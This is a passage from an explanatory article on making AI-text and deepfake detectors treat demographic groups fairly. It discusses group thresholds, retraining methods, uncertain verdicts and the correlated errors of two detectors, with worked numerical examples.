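If one threshold treats groups unequally, a university or platform could use several. Jang, Shi and Wang, in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, proposed a general method for learning one threshold per demographic group. Methods of this kind broadly work as follows:

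1. Collect items whose origin is known and sort them into groups.
2. Run the tool on all of them.
3. Count the errors in each group at many possible thresholds.
4. Choose the set of thresholds that best meets a goal, such as equal FPRs.
5. Identify the group of each new item and apply that group's threshold.

FairOPT, the method in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization* (2025), groups texts by features such as length and writing style, which a university can measure without asking who wrote the essay. Across nine detectors and three collections, FairOPT reduced disparity on five fairness measures by 27.4% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%. Most of the disparity remains. An FPR gap of four percentage points, if reduced by the same proportion, would still be 2.9 points. The 27.4% combines several measures, so the reduction in false accusations could be larger or smaller.

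*MoSEs* (2025) goes further and estimates a threshold for each text from its own features. Two students would then face different thresholds only if their essays differed, but the same score could still flag one essay and clear the other, which a student might find odd.

For deepfakes, Brown and Russell compared three methods in a framework they call Face-Fairness. FF-Max gives each of 14 groups, defined by gender and ethnicity, its own threshold. It tries thresholds in steps of 0.01 and picks those that give the worst-served group the highest accuracy on a calibration set. FF-Discover does the same for clusters of similar-looking faces, so it needs no demographic labels. Face-Feature Tuning (FFT) uses a small neural network to produce a corrected score from the detector's score and 512 numbers that describe the face, without using groups.

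The table shows the results for the Xception detector on a collection called OpenForensics.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for worst-served group | FPR gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 94.9% | 92.9% | 5.3 points |
| FF-Max | 92.7% | 87.0% | 18.7 points |
| FF-Discover | 94.1% | 92.6% | 6.3 points |
| FFT | 95.6% | 94.1% | 6.3 points |

Contrary to its designers' aims, FF-Max more than tripled the FPR gap and lowered accuracy for 12 of the 14 groups. One likely reason is that some groups had few faces in the calibration set, so the best threshold there was partly due to chance. FF-Max is also designed for high accuracy in the worst-served group, but two groups can have the same accuracy and very different FPRs.

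FFT did better, but it didn't reliably make false positives more equal. It improved accuracy for 13 groups, though the FPR gap grew by a point. On a harder test with an unfamiliar type of fake, it raised accuracy from 41% to 64%, but the FPR gap widened from 35 points to 41.

### Guessing, imitation and the law

Applying group thresholds requires knowing or guessing each person's group. Brown and Russell had a program guess gender and ethnicity from the face, and such programs make mistakes. In the earlier two-group example, separate thresholds gave both groups an FPR of 1%. If the university wrongly put a tenth of group B into group A, those writers would still have an FPR of 3.4%, and the average for B would be 1.24%. That average is much lower than under a single threshold, but the misassigned writers don't benefit. They may be the hardest to classify, such as students who grew up with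 two languages.

Another objection is that raising the threshold for one group makes it easier to cheat in that group. A student who knows that the university demands stronger evidence against second-language writers could claim to be one, or tell a chatbot to write like one. In the example, a cheat from group A who passed as a member of group B would have a 57% chance of being caught instead of 75%.

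The university can limit this by using language records from enrolment, before students know what they will submit. Even if every cheat passed as a member of B, the tool would still catch as many of them as it would if the higher threshold applied to everyone. Groups based on the text itself are harder to protect, because a student can easily change an essay's length or style.

The law is a more serious obstacle. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests for people of different races, sexes or national origins. An employer who applied group thresholds to job applicants' writing samples could face a claim. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, so even collecting the group labels may be a problem.

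Defenders can reply that thresholds based on length or genre need no demographic data, and that a single threshold already produces different results for different groups. Brown and Russell recommend FFT partly because collecting demographic labels can be legally or ethically problematic, but they also say that it implicitly infers proxies for those labels from the face. A court might see little difference between asking for someone's ethnicity and computing a correction from the features that reveal it.

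### Retraining for equal rates

A developer can instead try to make the detector itself treat groups equally. Ezeakunne and colleagues try this for deepfakes with a method called Intersectional Invariant Learning. During training, the method presents six groups, defined by gender and skin tone, equally often and penalises differences between their scores on genuine faces. It also repeatedly searches for the division of the groups that produces the largest difference in the detector's performance between the parts, and discourages the detector from relying on clues that work in only some of them. The method needs group labels for training but not for screening pictures later.

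On the AI-Face test set, the new detector had an FPR of 2.4%, against 11.0% for PG-FDD, the best competing detector designed for fairness. No group's FPR exceeded 3.4%, and the new detector caught more than 97% of the fakes in every group. PG-FDD's high FPR is partly due to its threshold. Raising the threshold until the FPR equalled the miss rate would put both at about 5%, still above the 1.6% at which the new detector's two rates are equal.

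Equal false positive rates are a poor goal by themselves. In one experiment, Ezeakunne and colleagues kept the penalty for unequal rates but removed the part that discourages the detector from using group-specific clues. The detector began to flag every picture, so all groups had the same false positive rate of 100%.

The gains also shrank when they tested the detector separately on the collections that make up much of AI-Face. On FaceForensics++, its FPR was 13.1%, and the larger of its gaps in FPR and detection rate was 24 percentage points. PG-FDD had an FPR of 2.7% there but a gap of 56 points. A platform that mostly received videos like these would have to choose between fewer false flags in total and more evenly distributed errors.

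### A cap for the worst-off group

Most schools and newsrooms can't retrain a commercial detector, but they can apply the cap to the group with the highest FPR instead of to the average. In the two-group example, the university would use the higher threshold for everyone, which lowers group B's FPR to 1% but cuts detection from 75% to 57%. It would need group labels only for its calibration texts, so it would avoid guessing students' groups and much of the legal trouble of using separate thresholds.

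Such a cap takes a lot of evidence to verify. If a tool flags none of 600 honest texts from a group, the university can be 95% confident that the group's FPR is below 0.5%. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 unflagged texts. Few institutions have that many older essays from their smaller groups, and a cap protects only the groups someone thought to test. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) describes a combination of detectors that lowered the FPR on academic text, but the student essays had no demographic labels, so the researchers could not check whether every group benefited.

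### Uncertain verdicts

A tool can also use two thresholds and return "uncertain" for scores between them, which is better than guessing about a text as short as a 40-word review. In Jabarian and Imas's test, OriginalityAI effectively did this for some very short texts by returning an error about their length.

But uncertain verdicts aren't spread evenly across groups either. Suppose the university in the two-group example flags essays that score at least 2.83 and calls those between 2.33 and 2.83 uncertain. About 0.8% of honest essays from A and 2.4% of those from B would be uncertain. If teachers take no action on uncertain essays, this protects B. If they treat "uncertain" as a milder accusation, B's members are again under suspicion more than three times as often as A's. The university also has to accept calling 18% of AI essays uncertain.

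### A second check

Multiplying two tools' FPRs gives the rate at which both wrongly flag the same essay only if their errors are independent. In that case, two tools with an FPR of 1% each would both flag about one in 10,000 human-written essays.

Suppose 2% of honest students write in a style that both tools often mistake for AI text. Each tool has a 40% chance of flagging an essay by one of these students and a 0.2% chance of flagging one by any other honest student. For any one student, the two tools err independently.

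| | Unusually AI-like style | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest essays | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by one given tool | 800 | 196 | 996 |
| Flagged by both | 320 | fewer than 1 | about 320 |

Each tool has an overall false positive rate of almost exactly 1%, but both tools wrongly flag the same 320 essays, rather than the ten expected if their errors were independent. The second tool clears nearly all the other students, but students with the AI-like style still have a 16% chance of being flagged by both.

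Detectors vary in how often they make the same errors. The 2023 detectors mostly relied on the same language model and often flagged the same TOEFL essays, while Binoculars and the open version of Pangram made nearly independent errors on older web pages. Smirnov found that a single common factor explained 32% of the variation among eight trained detectors and one that uses perplexity, compared with the roughly 11% expected if the nine had nothing in common. Their errors overlap, but a second detector can still add information. An institution can measure the overlap between two tools by running both on its own older essays and counting how many they both flag.

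A check that does not depend on writing style would help the students in the 2% more than the second detector does. If conversations about drafts and sources cleared 90% of one tool's 996 false flags, regardless of the student's writing style, about 100 would remain, less than a third as many as after the second detector.
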